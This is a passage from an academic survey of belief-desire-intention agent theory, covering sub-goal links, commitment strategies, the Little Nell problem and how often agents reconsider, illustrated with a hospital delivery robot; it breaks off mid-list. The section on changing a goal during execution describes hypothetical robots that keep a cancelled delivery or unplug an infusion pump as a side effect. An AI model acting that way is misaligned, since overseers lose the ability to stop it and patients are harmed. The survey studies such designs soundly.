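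Persistence determines how long a goal lasts, but does not make the agent act on it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh showed this with an example that Creel recounts. Singh supposes that he has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He also supposes that he is always right when he believes Kohl is there, and that he never concludes Kohl will not get there. Cohen and Levesque assumed that agents eventually drop every such goal, and Singh can drop this one only after believing that Kohl has reached the top. Since that belief would be correct, it follows that Kohl will reach the top even if neither man tries to make it happen.

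In the 2007 paper *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, which has the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger fix this by assuming that agents do not put off their commitments forever. An agent that stays committed to $p$, and does not come to see $p$ as impossible, must at some point believe it has a plan that is about to achieve $p$.

Creel and colleagues also address Singh's complaint that an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. In the original theory, intending an action means having a persistent goal of having done it, and an agent can only have a persistent goal that it believes is currently false. A lumberjack who has just swung an axe believes that the swing is done, so cannot intend another. The fix is to attach an outcome to each action. The lumberjack intends the next swing in order to make a deeper cut than the last one, and that deeper cut has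 not been made yet. Creel and colleagues conclude that agents should intend actions for their effects and not for their own sake, which builds a means-end link into every intended action.

### Storing a sub-goal with its parent

Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* (2009) builds the link between a sub-goal and the goal it serves into the agent's list of goals. The agent ranks its goals by number, with level 0 the most important. These goals may conflict, and are closer to desires in the sense used here. At every step the agent goes down the list from level 0 and chooses to pursue each goal that is possible and compatible with those it has already chosen. It keeps the others on the list as inactive goals.

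In one example from the literature, an agent has three goals, in descending order of priority: always being rich (level 0), eventually getting a PhD (level 1) and always being happy (level 2). It knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so it chooses to be rich and happy and skips the PhD. If it then goes bankrupt, it can no longer always be rich, so it chooses the PhD and has to skip happiness.

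The agent changes its list of goals with three actions. The action $\text{adopt}(\varphi)$ adds the goal $\varphi$ at the bottom, and $\text{drop}(\varphi)$ removes it. The action $\text{adopt}(\psi,\varphi)$ adopts $\psi$ as a sub-goal of $\varphi$. The agent can perform it only if it has the goal $\varphi$ and does not have $\psi$. This action adds a new entry containing both goals, $\varphi\wedge\psi$, at the bottom of the list. If $\varphi$ appears in several entries, the action copies each of them and adds $\psi$ to the copy.

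When an agent drops a goal, it also removes every entry that implies that goal. Dropping the parent goal $\varphi$ therefore removes the sub-goal's entry, "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", because that entry implies $\varphi$. If the agent drops only the sub-goal $\psi$, it keeps the parent, since $\varphi$ does not imply $\psi$.

Suppose the agent believes that it can stay rich by always working hard, and can work hard by always being energetic. It adopts working hard as a sub-goal of being rich, and being energetic as a sub-goal of working hard, but then drops the goal of working hard.

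| Level | At the start | After adopting hard work | After adopting energy | After dropping hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | blank | blank | rich, work hard and energetic | blank |
| 3 | blank | rich and work hard | rich and work hard | blank |
| 2 | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| 1 | PhD | PhD | PhD | PhD |
| 0 | rich | rich | rich | rich |

Levels 3 and 4 both imply hard work, so if the agent drops hard work, both levels become empty and it also loses the goal of being energetic. Level 0 does not mention hard work, so the agent still has the goal of being rich and can look for another way to reach it.

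Suppose the agent drops the goal of being rich while all five levels are full. Levels 0, 3 and 4 contain that goal, so the agent loses all three entries and keeps only the PhD and happiness. The PhD is now the highest goal, so the agent chooses it and skips happiness, which it had been pursuing. Dropping one parent goal removes everything beneath it and can also change which unrelated goals the agent pursues.

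Bankruptcy has a similar effect, even though the agent drops nothing. All three entries include being rich, so all three become impossible, and the agent stops choosing hard work and energy along with riches. Cohen and Levesque's definition permits the agent to give up the means when the parent goal goes, but does not require it. Here the agent has no entry from which it could still pursue hard work for the sake of riches.

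The design puts a new sub-goal at the bottom of the list, however important its parent is. In the example, hard work is at level 3, below happiness at level 2. If hard work made the agent unhappy, the agent would choose riches and happiness and skip hard work, even if it knew no other way of staying rich. Such an agent lacks the means-end coherence that Bratman and colleagues required. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that the order in which an agent adopts goals affects which ones it pursues, and suggest letting the agent state a goal's priority when adopting it.

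Sub-goals that serve more than one goal are also a difficulty, because an agent cannot adopt a goal it already has. If the hospital robot has adopted the goal of a full battery for the delivery, it cannot also record that its night patrol needs one. When the nurse cancels the delivery, the robot drops the charging goal and has to adopt it again for the patrol. Khan and Lespérance assume in their definition that a sub-goal has only one parent goal, a restriction they planned to relax.

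They call their agent an idealization because it recomputes its best set of goals at every step, which Bratman's theory was meant to avoid. Khan's later thesis adds a version of the agent that keeps its current intentions even when a more important but incompatible goal becomes available.

### The thirsty agent

Working programs need the same link in a form that an interpreter can execute. In 2007 Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, built it into CANPLAN2, a language that extends CAN and its successor CANPLAN. All three have the construct

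$$\text{Goal}(\varphi_s,\ P,\ \varphi_f)$$

The agent is to make the success condition $\varphi_s$ true by running the program $P$, and to give up if the failure condition $\varphi_f$ becomes true. The developer writes $P$ as an event, such as *!charge battery*. If the program finishes and $\varphi_s$ is still false, the agent can try again. If $\varphi_s$ becomes true while the program is running, the goal has succeeded, even if something other than the program made it true.

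An ordinary sub-goal such as *!charge battery* has no success condition, so a plan for it can finish and count as a success even if the battery is still flat.

In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent adopts the sub-goal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. The sensible response, which CANPLAN2 produces, is to give up on soda, keep the goal of quenching the thirst, and buy water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason is based, may instead drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching its thirst, because it cannot carry out the next step. A CANPLAN agent may wait in the shop indefinitely for a soda delivery.

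The difference comes from the rule for retrying a goal. In CANPLAN, when the plan for buying soda got stuck, the interpreter restarted the soda goal from the beginning. Because a restart counted as a step, the soda goal could always take another step, so the interpreter never treated the plan for quenching thirst as stuck and never tried the plan for buying water.

CANPLAN2 restricts restarts. The interpreter stores the original set of plans for a goal next to the plan it is currently running. It may restart the goal only if the current plan is stuck *and* differs from the stored set. In the shop, this works as follows:

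1. The agent's plan is to take a can from the shelf and pay for it. The shelf is empty, so the plan is stuck.
2. The current plan differs from the stored set, so the interpreter restarts the soda goal and brings back all the original plans for buying soda.
3. None of these plans applies, because there is no soda. What the interpreter is running is now identical to the stored set, so it cannot restart the goal again, and the soda goal is stuck.
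4. The interpreter goes up one level to the goal of quenching thirst. The plan for buying water can run, so it replaces the soda goal.

CANPLAN2 also keeps a stuck plan unless another can start immediately, whereas CANPLAN dropped the plan first and then looked for another. If the shop had no water either, a CANPLAN2 agent would keep its soda goal and wait, which makes sense if the shelf might be restocked.

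The table compares the languages in three situations. It assumes that the CANPLAN and CANPLAN2 programs give success conditions for both goals.

| Situation | AgentSpeak | CANPLAN | CANPLAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soda sold out, water available | may drop the thirst goal | may wait for soda | buys water |
| Soda sold out, no water | may drop the thirst goal | may wait for soda | waits until a plan can run or a failure condition is true |
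| A friend hands over a drink on the way | carries on to buy soda | may carry on to buy soda | drops both goals |

In the last situation, the thirst goal succeeds before the agent reaches the shop. CANPLAN2 checks success and failure conditions at the end of every cycle. The soda goal is part of the program for quenching thirst, so when the interpreter removes that program, it also removes the soda goal. The developer does not have to write a separate condition linking the two goals.

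Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a goal with a success condition only in certain cases. It can drop any such goal if it has achieved the goal or if the goal's failure condition is true. It can also drop a sub-goal if a goal above it has succeeded or failed, if the sub-goal is stuck while a higher goal has another plan that can run and no level in between has one, or if the sub-goal belongs to a higher goal that the agent was trying to reach by planning ahead and no complete plan for that higher goal exists. They call this commitment "flexible single-minded". A single-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer believes it can. CANPLAN2 also lets the agent abandon a sub-goal in favour of another way of achieving its parent goal.

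This works only when the soda goal gets stuck. Sardina and Padgham assume that if a plan applies, the agent has good reason to expect it to succeed. Suppose the agent has a rule for walking to the next shop, and every shop has sold out of soda. The rule always applies, so the soda goal never gets stuck, and the agent keeps walking from shop to shop, even though it passes bottles of water. The developer would have to add a failure condition, such as having tried three shops.

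### Foreseen results that are not sub-goals

A plan usually has some results that do not serve its goal. A patient who goes to the dentist for a filling may be certain that it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. The *side-effect problem* is how to define a logic of intention that distinguishes expecting a result from intending it. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) also call it the "package deal" problem.

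The difference matters because an agent works towards its intentions. As Khan points out, an agent that intended the pain would seek it out if the filling turned out to be painless. The hospital robot may know that a chime sounds whenever it opens the laboratory door. The open door is a sub-goal, so if the door stays shut, the robot should try something else. If the door opens silently, the robot should not try to make it chime.

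Logics based on possible worlds have trouble separating a goal from its expected side effects. A patient may want a tooth filled while believing that every filling hurts. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint, the patient can choose only worlds that the patient considers possible. Every chosen world with a filling therefore includes pain, and since the patient wants the filling, all the chosen worlds have one. By definition, pain is then one of the patient's goals.

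Their solution is to require an intention to be a persistent goal, and the goal of being in pain need not persist. Suppose the patient reads about a new anaesthetic and stops believing that fillings must hurt. The patient can now choose worlds with a filling and no pain. The patient then no longer has the goal of being in pain, despite not believing that the pain has happened or that it never will. This violates the last clause of the definition, so the pain was never a persistent goal and the patient never intended it.

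Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this depends on the patient changing their mind. The anaesthetic makes no difference to a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. Creel's thesis lists the inference from the goal of having the filling to the goal of being in pain as invalid even for such a patient, and it can fail in some cases. The patient may already be in pain, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is currently false. Or the patient may learn that the tooth is beyond repair, and give up both goals while still thinking that pain is possible. But the objection holds in the ordinary case, where the patient is free of pain until the appointment and the filling goes as planned, because the goal of being in pain then lasts just as long as the goal of having the filling.

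Rao and Georgeff's alternative makes intention a basic notion, on a level with belief and goal. Each of their worlds is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. For every world the agent considers possible, there must be a goal world that is a pruned version of it, containing only some of its branches. There may also be goal worlds that match nothing the agent considers possible. The formula

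$$\text{GOAL}(\varphi)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}\big(\text{inevitable}\ \Box(\varphi\to\gamma)\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\text{GOAL}(\gamma)$$

can then be true. In words, the agent has the goal $\varphi$ and believes that $\varphi$ will always bring $\gamma$ with it, whatever happens, but does not have the goal $\gamma$. Rao and Georgeff prove that this is possible even if the agent never stops believing in the connection, and that the same holds for intentions. The patient can still use the belief in planning, for example by taking along a strong painkiller.

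To keep pain from being a goal, the logic needs a goal world that the patient believes is impossible, one in which the filling does not hurt. This is odd, because people who accept that a filling will hurt do not seem to need a painless one among their aims to avoid aiming at pain. The logic also still implies some unwanted intentions. If an agent intends $\varphi$ and intends that $\varphi$ lead to $\gamma$, then it intends $\gamma$. It also intends every logical truth, such as that the laboratory door is either open or not open.

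Creel and colleagues later accepted that Cohen and Levesque's theory avoids many unwanted intentions, but "for the wrong reasons", and said that a vestige of the problem remains in both the original theory and their own revision. They do not say what the right reasons are. A plausible one is that the pain does nothing to repair the tooth, which would be true even if the patient could never change their mind about dentistry. Persistence is a poor test of usefulness, because a useless side effect can last as long as a useful means.

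Khan and Lespérance distinguish goals that follow from a single active entry in the agent's ranked list of goals from those that are merely true in all the chosen worlds. If a patient's list includes "teeth fixed", that is a goal of the first kind, while pain is only a goal of the second kind because no entry mentions it. Classic BDI programs make a similar distinction. A robot tries to get a door open because one of its plan rules contains *!door open*, but it doesn't try to make a chime sound because no rule contains that goal.

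Side effects can be harmful even when they are not among an agent's goals. If the robot unplugs the infusion pump to use its socket, stopping the pump is not its goal, and if someone plugs the pump back in, the robot will unplug it again only to get at the socket. An adoption filter, which checks goals before they become intentions, would not catch this effect because "pump stopped" is not among the candidate goals. A developer has to look for such effects in the agent's actions.

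### Sub-goals that outlive their reason

A sub-goal is *orphaned* if the agent still pursues it after its parent goal has gone. The table shows what each approach implies for the hospital robot on its way to the charging dock, assuming the robot needs a full battery only for the delivery and learns what has happened.

| How the robot holds the charging goal | The nurse cancels the delivery | A porter delivers the sample first |
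|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | charges anyway | charges anyway |
| Persistent goal relative to having the delivery goal | may stop or carry on | may stop or carry on |
| Entry in a ranked list, stored with the delivery goal | stops if it drops the delivery goal | charges unless it also drops the delivery goal |
| Sub-goal inside a CANPLAN2 delivery goal | stops if the failure condition covers cancellation | stops if the success condition is that the sample has arrived |

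The ranked list handles the porter's delivery badly because achieving a goal does not drop it. The robot has an entry for "sample delivered and battery charged", so after the porter delivers the sample, the robot still tries to charge its battery. Khan and Lespérance say at the outset that an agent should drop a sub-goal when it achieves the parent, but their rules for sub-goals cover only parents that the agent drops or finds impossible. Explicitly dropping the delivery goal would clear the entry, but a developer would have to make sure that the robot does this.

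If the nurse cancels the delivery, the lift call that the robot starts as a separate intention is also orphaned. Storing the link to the parent goal does not solve every problem, because every method in the table relies on the robot's beliefs. If the hospital's network is down and the cancellation never arrives, the robot charges its battery and sets off with the sample, however its developer stored the goal.

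An unnecessary charge does little harm, but an orphaned goal of opening the laboratory door is more serious, since the robot might open it at night with no sample to hand over. Opening the door would then serve no other goal the robot has, so it would be a top-level goal by definition, although neither the developer nor the nurse gave it to the robot as one.

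## When an agent keeps or gives up an intention

If the designer has linked a sub-goal to its parent goal, the agent drops the sub-goal when it no longer has the parent goal. A top-level intention has no parent, so the agent needs another rule, called a *commitment strategy*, for giving it up.

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff reject two simple rules for when an agent should reconsider its action. The first, from decision theory, is to choose the best action again whenever the world changes. An air-traffic system following this rule could still be working out an efficient landing order when the wind changed and made its figures useless. Bratman and colleagues had already warned that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will undermine its starting assumptions. The second rule, which ordinary computer programs follow, is to run to the end without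 checking whether the result is still worth having. An air-traffic system following this rule could go on guiding aircraft to landing times they could no longer meet.

Rao and Georgeff's compromise is for the agent to reconsider an intention only after a significant change, which assumes that it can recognise such changes almost instantly. A commitment specifies what the agent undertakes to maintain and the termination condition under which it may stop. The agent can commit itself only to intentions, because it has no direct control over its beliefs and desires.

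### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff had defined three strategies in 1991, using the logic in which each possible world is a tree of future courses of events. *Inevitable* means "on every branch" and *optional* means "on at least one branch". $\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true now or at some later time. $U$ again means "until", but $a\ U\ b$ is also true if $b$ never becomes true and $a$ stays true forever. Let $I$ be $\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\ \Diamond\varphi)$, the intention that $\varphi$ come true whatever happens. For the hospital robot, $\varphi$ is "the sample is at the laboratory".

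A *blindly committed* agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded:

$$I\ \to\ \text{inevitable}\big(I\ U\ \text{BEL}(\varphi)\big)$$

A *single-minded* agent may also stop when it no longer believes that success is possible:

$$I\ \to\ \text{inevitable}\big(I\ U\ (\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\ \Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

An *open-minded* agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal:

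$$I\ \to\ \text{inevitable}\big(I\ U\ (\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\ \Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

The third formula covers impossibility implicitly. In this logic, an agent can intend only its goals, and it can have a goal only if it believes the goal is possible. An open-minded robot that sees the sample tube smash therefore loses both the goal and the intention.

Under the same two requirements, the blind agent would have to stop intending the delivery if it came to believe that the tube had smashed, but its axiom forbids this. It can obey the axiom only by not forming the belief. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff accordingly described a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

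Suppose the robot is on its way to the laboratory when it receives one of three pieces of news.

| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor has cancelled the test | delivers the sample | delivers the sample | stops if the news removes the delivery goal |
| The tube has smashed | refuses to believe it | stops | stops |
| A porter has taken the tube ahead to the laboratory | stops | stops | stops |

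The blindly committed robot can believe that the doctor has cancelled the test, because the sample could still reach the laboratory, but it cannot change its goal in response. The single-minded robot can give up the goal only if it also stops believing that delivery is possible, and the cancellation is no reason to stop believing that.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that agents never put off their intentions forever, so every intention ends at some point. From this they prove that a blind agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, and that it really will succeed if all its beliefs are true. This result depends on the assumptions. A blind robot with a smashed tube can satisfy them only by falsely believing that the sample has arrived. A real program would more likely keep trying, which breaks the assumption that every intention ends. The corresponding proofs for the other two strategies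 require the agent to keep believing that success is possible, or to keep the goal, and Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent cannot ensure either.

### Changing a goal during execution

A blindly committed robot gives up its intention to deliver the sample only when it believes the sample has arrived. A designer who wants to cancel the delivery can therefore do so through the robot's reasoning only by deceiving it. Otherwise, the designer has to wait for the robot to finish or cut its power.

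A single-minded robot also gives up its intention if it believes the delivery is impossible, but this is of little use to a designer who has changed their mind. The designer would have to make the delivery impossible or make the robot believe that it is. Locking the laboratory door would not be enough, because the robot would try the hatch.

Only the open-minded robot drops an intention because its goal has changed. The designer still has to connect the nurse's order to the goal, for example with a rule that removes the delivery goal when the nurse cancels the delivery. Anything else that removes the goal will also end the delivery, so this strategy makes the intention less secure. If the robot can revise its own goals, it may abandon the designer's goal when nobody has asked it to.

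An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would stop if the nurse cancelled the delivery. But if the nurse only wanted it to charge at a different dock, it would keep to its chosen dock as long as it believed that dock would work.

Agents built on language models often have no commitment strategy in this sense. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that an entry in a task list is not a BDI commitment unless the surrounding software records why it is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, suspend or abandon it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* gives new evidence, failed preconditions and too much risk as examples of triggers for reconsideration. A designer who wants to be able to change the goal would have to add new orders to that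 list.

### The Little Nell problem

An agent can also give up too easily. In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a case in which Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. Dudley Doright has time to reach her and untie her, so he forms the intention to do it. He is confident in his plan, so he now believes that Nell will be rescued. When he next reviews his intentions, he drops this one as unnecessary because he believes its goal will be achieved, and the train kills Nell.

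Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, argues that each step of Dudley's reasoning has some merit. People who intend to do something normally believe that they will act on the intention and that their plan is sound, so they believe they will succeed. They need this belief to make further plans. For example, someone who intends to spend August in London can plan to see a play there that month. It is also sensible to drop an intention that has become unnecessary. Thomason's example is Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend until a friend says she will bring some.

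It is hard to find a rule that lets Alex give up his intention but requires Dudley to keep his. Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is the belief that Nell *might* die, which he can keep even while he expects to save her. Thomason objects that Alex may reasonably cancel his trip even though his friend might forget the beer. Agents would also have too many reasons to act if mere possibilities counted as reasons. A share price might rise or fall, so an investor would have reasons both to buy and to sell.

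Under Cohen and Levesque's account of persistent goals, Dudley may not give up his intention to save Nell until he believes that she is safe or that he cannot save her. Thomason thinks this makes agents too stubborn, since Alex would have to buy the beer. He says their theory lets an agent drop an intention only in these two ways, but this overlooks the relativised goals that they introduced to make it less strict. He also suggests that stubbornness may do no harm in robots that receive their high-level goals as commands. But people withdraw commands, and the hospital robot needs to be able to stop when they do.

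Rao and Georgeff say the problem does not arise for their single-minded agent. The agent believes it will succeed if it carries out its intended actions and keeps its beliefs while doing so, and it can work out that it may fail otherwise. Their three axioms also protect Dudley more directly, because they release an agent that believes $\varphi$ is true now, and Dudley believes only that Nell *will* be safe. Interpreters that check for success in the present, such as the one in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), give the same protection. None of this helps Alex, whose friend has not arrived yet.

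Thomason's solution develops a remark of McDermott's, that Dudley needs to be able to think "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her". Thomason considers three versions of the rule:

- *Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did nothing.* This is how people usually put it, but it is unclear what doing nothing would be. If Dudley doesn't rescue Nell he will cook breakfast, and cooking is not doing nothing.
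- *Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did not act on this plan.* This is too narrow. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the tracks and Dudley picks the first. If he did not take it, he would take the second and Nell would still be saved, so the rule would tell him to drop the first plan.
- *Drop the intention if the goal would come about even if you did not act on any plan to achieve it.* Thomason adopts this version. Alex would have beer without any plan of his own, whereas Nell would die.

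McDermott did not try to formalise the idea, apparently because he could not see how to program it. Thomason describes two ways to do it. In the first, the agent works out what would happen if it went on with its other plans. Before the news about Nell, Dudley meant to make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel, so he only has to check what would happen to her if he spent the morning like that. In the second, the agent stores the reasons for its beliefs about the future and checks whether its belief that the goal will come about depends on its own intended actions. The hospital robot would then keep the delivery if it expected the sample to arrive because the robot was carrying it, and drop the delivery if a porter was about to collect the sample anyway.

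The rule gives no definite answer when two agents rely on each other. Suppose Dudley and his colleague Dick Daring each promise to rescue Nell if the other does not, and then lose contact. If each counts only on the other's promise, neither goes. If each also sees that the other will reason this way, both go, and with one more round of reasoning both stay home again. Thomason does not count this against his rule, because common sense gives no answer either. But a hospital with two robots would need an answer, and the robots' designer could decide which one goes.

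### How often to reconsider

A termination condition has no effect until the agent checks it, and checking takes time. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described a simulated world they built to study how often an agent should stop to think. An agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes, avoiding obstacles. Each hole is worth some number of points. Holes appear and disappear while the agent is working, so the one it is heading for may vanish and a better one may open nearby.

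Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider their intentions at fixed times. A *cautious* agent reconsiders at every clock tick, a *bold* agent reconsiders only when it has finished its current plan, and an agent between the two reconsiders after a set number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reopening decisions, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

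In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a richer Tileworld. Her agent could carry several tiles at once, though this burned more fuel, and it had to refuel at a station. It could also stockpile tiles and earn extra points by matching their shapes to holes. These additions gave it more to deliberate about. Pollack ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The least committed agent interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

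The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The difference was not large, but it was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates. The *t* statistic, which measures the difference against the variation between trials, was 1.12 at the slowest rate, rose to 7.00 at the seventh, and fell to 0.71 at the fastest. Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options come up, and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, an agent gains more by avoiding deliberation. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, and it loses more by passing over a good opportunity. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly every task.

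Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents performed best in the worlds that changed fastest, but Pollack's least committed agent never performed best. The difference in results may come from the agents' designs. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent ignored everything until its plan was complete, whereas Pollack's agents used the filter and override of the 1988 design, which let important options through. Commitment is less risky for an agent that can still notice an exceptional opportunity.

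### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In these experiments the designer fixed the degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), let the agent adjust it while running. They treat deliberation as one more action, with a value of its own. If $d$ is the act of deliberating, its estimated value is

$$\hat{U}(d) = \text{benefit}(d) - \text{time cost}(d)$$

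The benefit of deliberating is how much better the agent expects its next action to be as a result. The agent deliberates when this benefit is greater than the value of taking the next step of its current plan.

In their Tileworld the agent fills a hole just by reaching it, and every hole is worth the same, so deliberating means choosing the nearest hole. The general rule becomes a simple comparison. The agent keeps walking if

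$$\text{distance to intended hole}\ <\ \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated new holes since last deliberation}}$$

and deliberates otherwise. Suppose the intended hole is eight steps away and the average distance is 12. If the agent estimates that one new hole has appeared, it compares eight with 12 and walks on. With two new holes it compares eight with six and stops to think. It does not know when or where holes appear, only how fast the world tends to change.

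Schut and Wooldridge compared this *adaptive* agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

| Time to make a plan | Bold and cautious agents | Adaptive agent |
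|---|---|---|
| None | bold ahead until the rate of change reaches about 28, then cautious | ahead of both at every rate |
| Four steps | cautious suffers most, because it makes a new plan after every step | about as effective as bold, with far fewer moves |

The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when the world changed faster and, less obviously, when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more happens while the agent is planning, so the new plan goes out of date sooner.

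Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent correct, unchanging statistics for how often holes appear, an advantage that a robot in a hospital would lack. They planned to have later agents learn these statistics.

An agent may also need to reconsider because its plan was poor from the start. *PilotRL* (2025) tested a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks in BabyAI, another simulated grid world, and varied how often the model updated its plan. Its success rate was 14.96% lower when it updated every five steps than when it updated at every step. Its routes were shortest when it updated at every step, and averaged 18.2 steps with an update every two steps and 24.5 with an update every five. Frequent updates let the model correct a mistake before it led to others. The comparison somewhat favours updating at every step, because the model had been trained that way.

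Schut and Wooldridge present their method as a way to make agents more autonomous, because it moves the choice of commitment level from the designer to the agent. But their rule depends only on distance and new holes. A hospital robot using this rule would be least likely to reconsider its intention when it is just outside the laboratory, even if a nurse had ordered it to turn back.

### A cheap test for better options

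The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani doubts that this kind of estimate can work in general. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), he objects that a later model using the same two quantities ignores how many points a new hole is worth and how close it is. These omissions mattered little in the 2001 experiments, where all holes scored the same, but they would matter in most other tasks.

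He starts instead from the override that Pollack and Ringuette gave their Tileworld agent. It triggers deliberation if a new hole is worth more than the current one by a set number of points. An agent heading for a 7-point hole could ignore a 2-point hole and stop to consider a 9-point one. This works only where points are what matters. Suppose an agent with 99 points wants to reach 100 as soon as possible and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole opens next to the agent. The new hole is the better choice, but an override that compares points won't trigger deliberation.

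Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would solve this, but working out overall desirability is what deliberation does, so the test would cost about as much as the deliberation it was meant to save. Cariani therefore proposes comparing the separate factors that make an option desirable, and only those the agent knows at little or no cost. He calls them *known determinants*. An alternative triggers reconsideration if, for at least one determinant $d_i$,

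$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_{d_i}$$

where $\tau_{d_i}$ is a threshold set for that determinant. The agent compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. The proposal fits Bratman's view that people usually reconsider out of habit, without first deliberating about whether to do so. For Bratman, a decision not to reconsider can be reasonable because it comes from a reasonable habit.

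Suppose the hospital robot knows how urgent each job is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how many minutes it will take. It is carrying a routine sample with an urgency of 2 and has 10 minutes left. Under the test, it reconsiders if another job is more urgent by more than 3 points or quicker by more than 5 minutes.

| Alternative | Gain in urgency | Minutes saved | Does the robot reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
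| Emergency sample: urgency 9, 12 minutes | 7 | −2 | yes |
| Another sample: urgency 4, 6 minutes | 2 | 4 | no |
| Empty water jug: urgency 1, 2 minutes | −1 | 8 | yes |
| Return to base after the doctor cancels the test: urgency 0, 9 minutes | 0 | 1 | no |

The test handles the emergency correctly. It misses the second sample, which is better in both respects but not by enough in either, and it makes the robot stop to deliberate about a water jug. Cariani accepts errors of this kind because a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. He has not yet compared his proposal with others in simulations, and he calls for such a comparison.

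The last row is a more serious problem for a designer. Once the doctor cancels the test, the urgency of the current delivery falls to 0, but returning to base is no more urgent than the delivery and hardly any quicker. The robot therefore doesn't reconsider, and keeps carrying a sample that nobody wants. Cariani recognises that agents should sometimes reconsider because their beliefs or desires have changed, but his formula looks only for better alternatives. For the agent with 99 points, he suggests making the aim of reaching 100 a separate determinant. The hospital's designer could similarly add a determinant for whether a job matches the latest instructions, but would have to think of it before the robot set out.

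## Where top-level goals come from

In the simplest BDI programs, the developer writes every top-level goal before the program starts. In others, the developer writes only the conditions under which a goal arises. A few programs learn those conditions from examples or can reject a goal someone assigns them.

### Five sources in working programs

Huber's *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999) describes JAM, a BDI system whose agents read their first goals from a text file when they start. The file marks each goal as something to achieve, perform or maintain, and can give it a number for its importance. A running agent can acquire more goals from its plans or from the Observer, an optional procedure that runs on every cycle and can take in messages and sensor readings.

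Sardina and Padgham name several other reasons for adopting a goal, including requests, social norms and the agent's own standing desires. The table gives examples for the hospital robot.

| Source | Example | What the developer fixes in advance | What happens at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial goal | patrol the ward tonight | the goal itself | the robot pursues it from the start |
| Request | deliver this sample | which requests the robot has plans for | a nurse supplies the goal |
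| Norm | staff and robots must report spills | the duty | a spill makes the duty apply |
| Maintenance goal | keep the battery above 20% | the level | the charge falls and the robot has to act |
| Motivation rule | clean a room when it is dirty | the rule | a new belief triggers the rule |

Of the five, requests give other people the most influence over an agent's top-level goals. In CANPLAN2, Sardina and Padgham's language, a request immediately starts a new intention. The agent can drop the intention if it has no plan that applies, but it has no step for considering whether to accept the request. Anyone who can post an event to such an agent can therefore give it a top-level goal.

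Unlike the goals in earlier examples, a maintenance goal doesn't end when the agent reaches the right state. A robot with the goal of keeping its battery above 20% has nothing to do about its battery at 60% charge, but it keeps the goal, even after each recharge.

### The cleaning robot's rule

Sardina and Padgham added a *motivation library* to CANPLAN2 so that an agent could take up goals without waiting for a request. Each rule in it has the form

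$$\psi\ \rightsquigarrow\ \text{Goal}(\varphi_s,\ !e,\ \varphi_f)$$

If the agent comes to believe $\psi$, it should consider adopting the goal on the right, with its success condition $\varphi_s$ and failure condition $\varphi_f$. Their example is a cleaning robot:

$$\text{RoomDirty}\wedge\neg\text{Busy}\ \rightsquigarrow\ \text{Goal}(\neg\text{RoomDirty},\ !\text{clean},\ \text{HasWork})$$

A robot that is not busy and believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of a clean room. It drops the goal if other work comes in.

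The interpreter applies these rules at the end of each cycle, after it has executed one step and taken in any news:

1. A sensor reports dirt, so the robot now believes that the room is dirty. It has no other work.
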